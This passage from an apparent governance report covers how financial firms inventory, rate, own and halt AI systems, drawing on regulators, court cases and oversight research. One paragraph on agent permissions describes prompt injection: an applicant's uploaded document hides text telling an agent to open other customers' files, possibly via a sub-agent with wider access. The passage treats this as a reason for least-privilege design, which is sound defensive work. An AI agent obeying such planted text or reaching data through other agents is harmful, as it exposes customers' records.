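The Dutch and American audits measured different things, so their results aren't directly comparable, even though the Dutch result looks worse. GAO looked mainly at the quality of what agencies had listed. The Dutch auditors measured how much of the AI that organisations knew about appeared in a public register. The organisations evidently had some knowledge of all 433 systems, because they told the auditors about them. Neither audit shows how much AI the organisations had overlooked. To estimate that, auditors would have to compare the inventories with evidence that doesn't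 depend on anyone's memory, such as purchase records and network logs.

US federal inventories have grown quickly since GAO's first review. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses across the government. In July 2025 GAO reported that the uses listed by 11 selected agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that their generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Some of this growth may come from better reporting rather than more AI, but the totals don't show how much. Inventories also go out of date quickly, and an agency that relied on its 2023 inventory a year later could have missed most of its generative AI uses.

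### Is a complete list worth the cost?

Firms object that they could spend more on listing minor uses than the information is worth. ASIFMA told MAS that a register with full details of every use, model, system and supplier feature would create an "immense operational burden" and could discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and a minimal set of facts for the rest. In Canada, firms asked OSFI whether they could exclude low-risk uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents and writing marketing emails, from the requirements for high-risk models.

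Regulators have accepted much of this. OSFI lets institutions make their own risk-based decisions about such uses. The FSB expects more detail for riskier uses. MAS leaves low-stakes uses to basic policies, and The Straits Times reports that these uses include summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials.

These thresholds reduce paperwork more than searching, because the card bank can't decide that a tool is harmless until it has found the tool and learned what people do with it. That decision may also need to change, since staff who started by proofreading emails with a chatbot might later ask it to draft letters explaining why the bank refused someone credit. A short entry with the tool's purpose, a contact and the date of the last check would take little effort and give the bank a record to compare with current use. ASIFMA's minimal set of facts would be close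 to this, so the two sides differ little on simple internal tools.

ASIFMA and MAS disagree more about suppliers. ASIFMA wanted MAS to cover AI that a firm buys directly and to leave out AI that suppliers use to provide other services. MAS's final guidelines hold firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it, according to The Business Times. ASIFMA's position is reasonable for AI that stays entirely within a supplier's business. The card bank gains almost nothing from knowing that its stationery supplier uses AI to write invoices. But if a credit data company uses AI to fill gaps in applicants' payment histories, the bank's scores depend on that AI, even if the bank never bought an AI product.

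## How do firms measure what a system can affect?

Once a firm has listed its AI systems, it has to rate how much harm each one could do, usually as high, medium or low. Financial regulators mostly leave the rating to the firm's judgement, Canada's government uses a scored questionnaire, and EU law sets the level according to the system's purpose.

### Exposure, purpose and inherent risk

Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much weight its output carries in decisions. A bank can often measure exposure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Assessing purpose requires judgement, but the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies generally treat a model as riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

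The bank also assesses inherent risk, which comes from the model itself. Greater complexity, more assumptions and poor or limited data all increase it. The bank then considers inherent risk alongside materiality, but the agencies give no formula for this. The card bank's neural network would rate high on both, since it covers every card applicant and is hard to interpret. A simple scorecard used for the same job would be equally material but have less inherent risk. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material.

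Even an accurate model can be high-risk if staff misuse it, so a rating applies only to a particular use. OSFI expects Canadian institutions to review a rating after events such as a drop in performance or a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure. The FSB observes that firms often try AI in minor operations and extend it to critical ones as they grow comfortable with it. A rating from the trial period will then be too low unless someone updates it.

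### Impact, complexity and reliance

Under Singapore's draft guidelines of November 2025, every assessment should cover impact, complexity and reliance. A consultancy's summary, Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), describes impact as the effect on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity covers opaque models and data problems, and reliance covers how far the firm depends on the AI for critical decisions or customer outcomes. The Straits Times reports that under the final guidelines, firms consider factors such as the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has.

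Suppose a loan officer at the card bank reads the score before deciding large credit limits, while the software uses the same score to decide small ones alone. The model is equally complex in both cases, but the bank relies on it more for the small limits. That difference disappears if the officer always agrees with the score. The FSB suggests that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, and the same check would work here. The bank would learn more about its reliance on the model from how often officers overrule the score than from a policy stating that an officer is present.

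The draft also asked firms to rate each system before and after applying controls, according to *Singapore*, a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie. The second rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains after controls. OSFI wants senior managers to see both ratings but does not expect firms to base their main oversight of a model on residual risk. Otherwise, if a control lowered a model's rating and the lower rating led to fewer reviews, the bank might not notice when the control stopped working.

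### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments use a more mechanical method, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate decisions about people or businesses. Officials answer questions about the project, the algorithm, the type of decision, the data and the likely effects. Each answer adds points, and the raw impact score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. Departments also earn points, through separate questions, for safeguards such as consultation and data checks. A department that earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points has its raw impact score reduced by 15%.

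The score places the system in one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV anything higher. At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan or backup system. Level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

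Two departments that give the same answers get the same level, which the American method cannot guarantee. But officials assess their own projects, and small changes near a boundary between levels can have large effects. For example, a system with a raw score of 54% belongs in level III, but with enough safeguards it drops to level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision.

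### The EU's categories

The EU AI Act sorts systems into categories and does not require a score. A company first checks whether the Act bans the practice, as it does some kinds of social scoring. It then checks whether the system is a safety component of certain regulated products or appears on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, so it would not cover the card bank's scoring model. Companies have few duties for most other systems, although they must, for instance, tell people who use a chatbot that they are dealing with AI.

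The EU and US methods can give opposite results. For example, a large bank might run a trial that uses a new model to assess 50 applicants for small loans. The EU would class the model as high-risk because of what it is used for, however few people it affects. Under SR 26-2, the bank could reasonably call the model immaterial because the loans are a tiny part of its business.

A model that checks every card payment for fraud would probably rank near the top under the American approach, because it affects a large volume of payments and helps to control the bank's losses. The EU's list, however, explicitly excludes AI that detects financial fraud from its entry on creditworthiness.

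Neither method is adequate alone. A firm can't avoid an EU category by claiming that its losses would be small, but the category doesn't distinguish a trial from a system that handles millions of cases. A bank subject to both could treat the legal category as a minimum and add controls where its own rating is higher.

### One faulty update, three systems

All these methods usually rate one model or use at a time. An invented example shows what that can miss. Each day, a lender uses one vendor's model to make 1,000 credit decisions, decide whether to block 4,000 suspicious payments and sort 600 complaints. The vendor issues an update that raises the error rate of each of the three systems by two percentage points, and nobody notices for 10 days.

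| System | Decisions a day | Extra wrong outcomes a day | Extra wrong outcomes in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Fraud blocks | 4,000 | 80 | 800 |
| Complaint sorting | 600 | 12 | 120 |
| All three | 5,600 | 112 | 1,120 |

The lender calculates each result by multiplying the number of decisions a day by the added error rate and the number of days. Suppose it tells the board about any fault that causes more than 1,000 wrong outcomes. Each system's owner would count fewer than that and report nothing. The three counts together would exceed 1,000, but the lender would add them up only if somebody knew that the problems had the same cause.

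If the lender noticed the problem after five days instead of 10 and immediately stopped the model or returned to the old version, it would have 560 wrong outcomes, half as many. Noticing earlier would not reduce the number if the lender could do neither.

The lender could also notice faults sooner if its teams shared warnings. Customers tend to complain quickly when a bank blocks a genuine payment, but a bad loan may take months to show up. Suppose the fraud team finds its fault after two days and the other teams take 10. If the fraud team fixes only its own system, the lender has 480 wrong outcomes: 160 from fraud, 200 from credit and 120 from complaints. If it also looks up the shared model in the inventory's dependency field and warns the other two teams, and all three stop using the update that day, the total is 224.

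These totals count every mistake equally, though some are more serious than others. A customer may clear up a blocked payment with one phone call, while a wrongly refused loan could prevent someone from buying a house. The lender would need to judge how serious each kind of mistake is separately from counting them, or the fraud system would dominate the rating simply because it makes more mistakes.

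Regulators recognise that problems in different systems can share a cause. The Federal Reserve and its partners call it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate, accounting for dependencies between models and for shared data, assumptions and methods. But a model that can handle credit, fraud and complaints is likely to be a general-purpose language model, which SR 26-2 does not cover. According to Baker McKenzie, Singapore's draft called for periodic reviews of aggregate risk across all AI. OSFI expects firms to rate bought models on a standalone basis, but also wants senior management to have a view of model risk across the enterprise.

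The lender could give the vendor's model its own entry, with a rating based on the combined 5,600 decisions. It would then treat an update from the vendor as a change to its most important system, even if each of the three uses looked moderate.

### When many firms share a provider

A similar fault could affect many firms at once if they all used the vendor's model. The FSB advises firms to record their exposure to AI providers and to those providers' own suppliers, and to plan an exit where the AI is material and high-risk. The firm could switch to a second provider or return to manual work. A single lender can protect itself this way, but it can't see how many competitors would turn to the same second provider at the same time.

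Heavy reliance on the same algorithms, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, can cause harm even when no system malfunctions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, modelled firms that hire from one pool of candidates and choose between a shared algorithm and their own independent judgement. They proved that sharing the algorithm can lead to worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Firms that share a ranking all make the same mistakes about the same candidates, while a firm that judges independently can spot someone whom another firm undervalued. Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm, because doing so improves its own hiring whatever the others choose.

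An invented example shows the effect on individuals. Three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would have repaid. All three refuse the same applicant in one of 1,000 such cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 100 of 1,000 if they use the same model in the same way. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so no lender would find the difference by testing its own system. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, since even those with different models look at much the same facts about an applicant.

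*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. In the experiments, systems that shared training data consistently failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks), and depended partly on how developers had adapted it.

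Buying from different providers may protect firms less than they expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more than chance would produce. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A second provider would still protect a lender against an outage or one vendor's bad update, but its model may make many of the same mistakes as the first provider's.

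### Regulators' powers over critical suppliers

Individual firms have little influence over large suppliers, so the UK and the EU have given financial regulators direct powers over some of these suppliers. In the UK, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, decides which suppliers are critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The regime exists because a failure at one widely used supplier could disrupt many firms or markets at once, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026).

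These suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Regulators can gather information from them, and can make and enforce rules specific to them. These powers cover only services that are systemic to finance, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

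HM Treasury named the first four critical third parties in July 2026: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's UK company. In November it added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The other three were Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*).

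None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud services, but oversight doesn't automatically extend to everything a designated company sells. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the government designate critical AI and cloud providers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the first four but said the government may need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows.

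The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. European authorities had designated 19 providers by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The list they published in November 2025 included large cloud, data and telecoms companies but no specialist AI developer. A lead overseer can demand information from a provider, inspect it, recommend changes and impose daily penalties if it refuses to cooperate with an investigation. If a provider ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend or stop using its service.

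Both regimes aim mainly to keep services running through cyberattacks and technical failures. In the invented lender's case, the vendor's model stayed online but gave worse answers. A regulator might learn of an outage within hours, but a small rise in errors spread across hundreds of firms could look like ordinary variation to each of them. Someone would have to compare results between firms to detect the rise.

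### An agent's access is part of its scope

If a model only produces a score, a firm can find its scope of impact by tracing where the score is used. An AI agent can also act, so its scope includes everything it has permission to read, change or send, even if its task doesn't require that access.

Suppose one of the card bank's agents checks whether applicants have sent the right documents, and handles 50 applications a day. The bank could let it read only those 50 files, or give it a general login to a database of two million customers, perhaps because that is quicker to set up. The agent's purpose is the same either way, but a fault or an attack could expose 50 people's records in the first case and two million in the second. The FSB therefore says firms should consider an AI's access to systems and sensitive data when they assess its risk.

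The FSB recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. The card bank would list what the agent has to do, grant it read access to open applications and withdraw access to each one when it closes. For agents that handle money, the FSB suggests further limits, such as requiring a person to approve transactions above a certain value and denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment.

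Such limits reduce the possible harm before anything fails. The lender with the faulty update could halve its losses by noticing sooner, because the mistakes built up steadily over days. But an agent with a general login could copy or delete a whole database in minutes, before a reviewer had opened the log. If the bank gives the agent access to only 50 files, the agent can copy or delete no more than those 50, even if nobody notices the fault.

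Permissions are also more dependable than instructions. The bank could tell the agent in its prompt to ignore other customers' files, but an applicant might upload a document with hidden text telling it to do the opposite (prompt injection). Even if the agent follows the hidden text, it can't open files that its login doesn't cover. But it might be able to ask another agent with wider access, so the bank has to count the permissions of every agent that this one can instruct. The FSB applies least privilege to sub-agents too.

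If limits are so tight that an agent constantly stops to ask for permission, it saves little time, and staff who receive dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people ask for more access when an agent gets stuck and rarely ask to remove that access afterwards. The FSB suggests monitoring which tools and records an agent uses, to detect when it strays beyond its task. The bank could use the same logs to find and remove permissions the agent never uses.

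It is less clear whether narrower access should also lower an agent's rating. If the bank treats the limit as part of the agent's design, inherent risk falls and the agent needs fewer reviews. If it treats the limit as a control, only residual risk falls, and under OSFI's approach the reviews should stay much the same. The choice could reasonably depend on how easily someone can undo the limit. If an administrator can restore full access by changing one setting, the bank would be safer keeping the higher rating.

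## What do a named owner and senior oversight add?

After a firm has listed and rated its AI systems, somebody has to act on the results. Each named owner does this for one system. The board and top executives make the decisions that no single owner can, such as how much risk the firm will accept and how much it will spend on controls.

### What each of them can decide

Suppose the card bank's refusal rate jumps from 20% to 35% in a week. The head of card lending, who owns the scoring system, has to find out why. She can send more cases to loan officers, question the supplier or restrict the model's use while her staff investigate. If she has to wait for a monthly committee meeting before doing any of this, she is little more than a contact listed in the inventory.

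The owner lacks the authority to fix other problems. Suppose the directors want a person to review every refusal, the bank refuses 400 applications a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes. The bank would need 100 hours of review a day, or about 14 reviewers working seven hours each. If it employs only four, each refusal gets about four minutes. The owner can report the shortage, but only her superiors can hire more reviewers or let some refusals go unreviewed.

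Senior people also settle conflicts between business and risk departments. The lending department might want the system to approve larger credit limits by itself, while the risk department objects that the existing loans are too new to show whether the scores are right. Both positions are reasonable, so someone senior to both departments has to decide.

The FSB suggests that directors see reports on failures as well as measures of adoption, such as time saved and uptake by staff. A board that saw only the hours saved would have little reason to slow adoption. The FSB also wants boards to revisit earlier decisions not to use AI, and to make sure that directors, senior managers and staff have the skills their roles require.

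One global bank in the FSB's case studies found that its departments could get no further by developing AI separately. It created a central AI group that reports to the chief executive, prioritises uses and applies the same risk standards everywhere. This gives one group a view of the whole bank. But the group's job is also to speed up adoption, so the bank still needs an independent risk function that can tell the group to stop.

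### The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

British financial regulators can hold senior people personally to account under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The regime began with banks in March 2016, after a parliamentary inquiry found that senior bankers had avoided responsibility for failures by claiming they had not known about them or that the decisions were collective. The regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

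A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. It must give the regulator a statement of responsibilities for each of these people, setting out the parts of the business they answer for. Larger firms also keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. Under the certification part of the regime, the firm itself must check every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

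If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that area, but only if it can prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had passed a law that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect.

The regulators do not prescribe a responsibility specifically for AI. Noon (2026) says in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* that the FCA and the PRA asked firms whether to create one, and that the feedback was against it. A manager who runs a business area therefore answers for the AI used in it, even if nobody has discussed this with them. At the card bank, the head of card lending might own the scoring system while her superior, the executive in charge of retail lending, answers to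 the regulators for it.

Several other executives could share that responsibility. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, and the chief risk officer, who normally runs risk controls. But it doubts that the manager of a business area could escape liability by blaming either of them. A separate AI responsibility would make it easier to know whom to contact, but it might also encourage the head of lending to treat a bad lending model as the AI executive's problem, which is a good reason not to create one.

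What counts as reasonable steps is much less clear. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, despite advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. Customers get decisions in two days instead of a month, and 95% get the same result as before, but the tool fails badly in the other 5% of cases and seriously harms those customers. Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but says the point is arguable under the current rules.

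The answer should depend partly on what the manager did about the warning. If she had the early decisions checked and could have withdrawn the tool within days, 5% is acceptable in a reasonable experiment. But the successful pilot is a poor defence if she learned about the failures from customers' complaints six months later.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

Members of Parliament thought the regulators had left too much of this unclear. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, said the "wait-and-see" approach of the FCA, the Bank of England and HM Treasury exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It called for the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm customers.

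The Bank rejected the "wait-and-see" description and pointed to its 2023 principles for model risk management, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA committed in March to sharing examples of good and poor practice. It had also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study the long-term effects of AI on retail finance.

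The Mills Review, published in July, recommended adapting the existing rules rather than writing new ones for AI. But Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) reports the review's concern that, under the senior managers' regime, opaque decisions and models whose performance drifts could make it harder to identify who is really responsible. They could also make it harder for managers to exercise meaningful control and to prove that they had.

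The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so nobody had a clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions. In the good examples, senior managers took reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their areas and sought expert help where they needed it. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance.

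These examples should help a firm that has not yet assigned responsibilities. They are less useful to the manager in Addleshaw Goddard's hypothetical, who had governance and a pilot and needs to know whether she did enough. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA describes its examples as illustrative and has proposed no new rules, so the publication falls short of the comprehensive guidance the committee requested.

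The law firm Ropes & Gray says that some firms have held back from using outside AI tools because they don't know who would be accountable for automated decisions. Although this caution protects customers from bad tools, it also means they miss the benefits of useful ones.

### Australia's version

Australia's similar Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms register their accountable persons with the regulators, and these people must take reasonable steps to prevent certain serious failures in their areas. The regime does not list AI as a separate responsibility. It relies more on pay and disqualification than on fining individuals. Firms must generally defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for four years or more, and reduce it if the person breaches their duties.

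### The fine on TSB's former chief information officer

No British regulator has yet tested the reasonable-steps duty in a prominent case about AI. The closest precedent concerns a failed computer migration at TSB, a British retail bank. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, when TSB still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. TSB planned to move its customers to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. SABIS relied on dozens of other suppliers.

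TSB made the switch over a weekend in April 2018. Customers' data arrived safely, but the platform began to fail immediately. Customers had trouble using branches, telephone banking, the website and the app, and some could see other people's accounts. The disruption affected all of TSB's branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in compensation. TSB commissioned an investigation by the law firm Slaughter and May, which later found that important tests had covered only one of the platform's two data centres.

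In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. His fine would have been about £116,600 if he had not settled early.

The PRA's final notice (2023) found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier, SABIS, properly. TSB had not formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work as the project went on. Before the switch, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready, but some of its own suppliers' confirmations were statements of what they expected to do, not evidence that they had done it. The PRA thought that Abarca should have questioned these confirmations further.

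A manager can therefore be liable for a complex system they did not build or fully understand. The PRA expected Abarca to ask whether the supplier had evidence for its assurances, not to predict the technical fault. Asking that takes persistence more than programming skill. The head of retail lending at the card bank could do the same by asking the vendor for its test results and having staff run the model on old applications where the bank already knows who repaid.

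Abarca settled, so no tribunal considered whether the PRA's standard was fair, and this one case can't show where the limits of liability lie. A migration also has a date on which someone must decide whether to proceed, while an AI system may deteriorate slowly after everyone has approved it. A regulator would find it harder to identify when a reasonable manager would have noticed.

### Do firms have accountable people who understand their AI?

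In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey of British financial firms, 84% of respondents had an accountable person for their AI framework and 72% said executive leadership was accountable for AI uses, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. This may be a sensible division of work between an owner, a risk officer and a committee, or it may mean that nobody is sure who acts first. The percentages don't show which. The person accountable for the framework also might not own any particular system.

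Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of firms in the latest survey, published in October 2026, had firm-wide AI policies or standards, and 84% had a central governance or model risk forum. Business leaders and executives were typically responsible for the systems and their outputs. Firms were more likely to have controls before deployment, such as human approval, than to monitor and review systems afterwards.

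Firms' understanding of their AI varies with who built it. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that in 2024 nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it. In 2026, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems. For the third-party systems that mattered most, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

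After the TSB case, that last figure should worry senior managers, because a manager whose main evidence is a vendor's letter is in much the same position as Abarca was. Some of the 81% of firms may still check what vendors tell them, since a contract can give a bank the right to inspect and test.

The survey is a limited measure of the sector. Of its 196 respondents, 105 completed the full version, which produced most of the detailed findings. Comparisons with 2024 are unreliable because the questions and the mix of firms changed. Firms also had a reason to sound organised, because they were describing their own arrangements to their regulators.

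### Does personal accountability change conduct?

In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because few banks would tell their supervisor that its main tool for improving behaviour had failed.

Better evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England, where new marriage laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to later marriages, so bankers who had married earlier had more family wealth at risk if their banks failed. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), the economists Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found that banks run by men who had married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The bankers didn't choose their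 wedding dates with bank regulation in mind, so the difference is easier to attribute to liability. But those who had married earlier risked much of their family's wealth, while a modern executive usually risks a fine, some deferred pay and a career.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong advice. Students who expected to explain their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid's advice against the other instruments more often, and made fewer mistakes from trusting it, than students who were accountable for something else or for nothing. The effect might fade over months of routine work, and a short experiment can't show whether it does.

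In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the psychological research and found that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify their decision-making process to an informed audience whose opinion they can't guess. People who learn this only after deciding tend to defend their decision. This supports the British duty, which judges the steps a manager took and not just the result, and it supports telling owners what they own before something goes wrong.

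### Blame without control

Giving a system an owner can also produce a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame for something they had little control over, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

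One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. Elish points out that years of automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and that the system returned control to them at an especially difficult moment.

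A later case fits the idea even better. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. US accident investigators blamed the operator's inattention, but also criticised Uber's weak safety practices and poor supervision of operators. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

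The senior managers' regime avoids part of this problem because it places responsibility higher up. Abarca, unlike a TSB branch clerk, had influence over the supplier and the timetable. The fine on him also didn't shield the bank, which paid almost 600 times as much. But the regime covers only senior managers, and firms decide whom to name as the owner of each system. A bank could choose a middle manager who has no budget and can't make the vendor answer questions, and then discipline her when the model fails.

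A named owner's best protection is a written record of what she asked for. If she requested 14 reviewers and the executives funded four, the record shows who accepted the risk. The executives also have a reason to take her request seriously, because they know a regulator may read the record.

### Can people oversee these systems at all?

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, show that evidence supports the proposed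 oversight, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

This matters for finance because firms rely heavily on human decisions to keep AI agents safe. Of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

Supporters of human oversight can reply that it fails when firms only appoint a reviewer. Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system, enough time, relevant skill and a reason to care about mistakes. The Mills Review takes a similar view and says firms should decide what reviewers see and how they record a challenge. Experiments only partly support this reply.

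The authority to reject an AI system's advice achieved little on its own in a large study for the European Commission. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. The card bank's loan officers could have the same difficulty if they are told only to use their judgement.

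Skill helps more, but bad advice can mislead even experienced people. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports on 27 radiologists who classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

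Changing the order of work can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by deciding for themselves first. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so a firm that followed its reviewers' preferences might choose the less effective one. Deciding first also takes time, which a reviewer with four minutes per file may not have.

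*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen results when the AI was better. A loan officer may therefore improve decisions about applicants with unusual circumstances that aren't in the model's data, but make routine decisions worse.

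These experiments mostly measure how well people judge one case at a time. An owner can also find mistakes by looking at thousands of results together. No reviewer could tell from a single file that the model has started refusing too many self-employed applicants, but the owner could see it in a monthly table. For this to help, the executives need to have paid for someone to produce the table, and the owner needs the power to change or stop the model.

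The owner can also measure how often the reviewers catch wrong refusals, which meets part of Green's demand for evidence. Each month she could add 50 refusals she knows are wrong to the reviewers' queue, before any letters go out, and count how many they catch. If they catch 20, she can estimate that they would miss about 60% of similar mistakes by the model. The directors can then decide whether to pay for better review, narrow the model's use or accept the mistakes.

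## What does it take to halt one system and keep the rest running?

An owner who decides to stop a system needs a way to do it. The organisation has to find out which software is at fault, switch it off and work out how to serve customers without it, and switching it off is usually the easiest of the three.

### The steps of a halt

Suppose the card bank's supplier updates the scoring model on a Monday night, and on Tuesday the model starts refusing most self-employed applicants. The bank wants to stop the model's decisions on new cards and leave everything else running.

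| Step | At the card bank | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | An alert shows that refusals of self-employed applicants have tripled | The refusals continue until enough people complain |
| Identify the system | Staff trace the refusals to the new version of the model | Staff stop the wrong system, or stop everything to be safe |
| Decide | The head of card lending orders a halt | Staff who could act wait for permission |
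| Cut off its ability to act | An administrator blocks the model from deciding on new cards | The model keeps refusing people while managers discuss it |
| Deal with actions under way | Staff hold back unsent refusal letters and reopen Tuesday's cases | Faulty decisions take effect after the halt |
| Switch to a fallback | Loan officers use an older scorecard | Applications pile up, and managers want the model back too soon |
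| Restart after review | Someone outside the lending team tests the repair on old applications | The same fault returns |

People tend to hesitate to halt a system because a manager who stops a healthy one gets blamed for the delays, while nobody may notice if a faulty one runs for an extra hour. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that committees with shared accountability tend to stall when speed matters most. They want one person to have the authority to halt a system, with clear conditions for using it, before anything goes wrong.

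The card bank could set such a condition in advance, so that the owner needs a reason to keep the system running rather than a reason to stop it. For example, if refusals in any occupation double within a day, the model stops deciding on new cards unless the owner can explain the change within half an hour.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2012. The firm's automated router, SMARS, split many customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August the router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated and described what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

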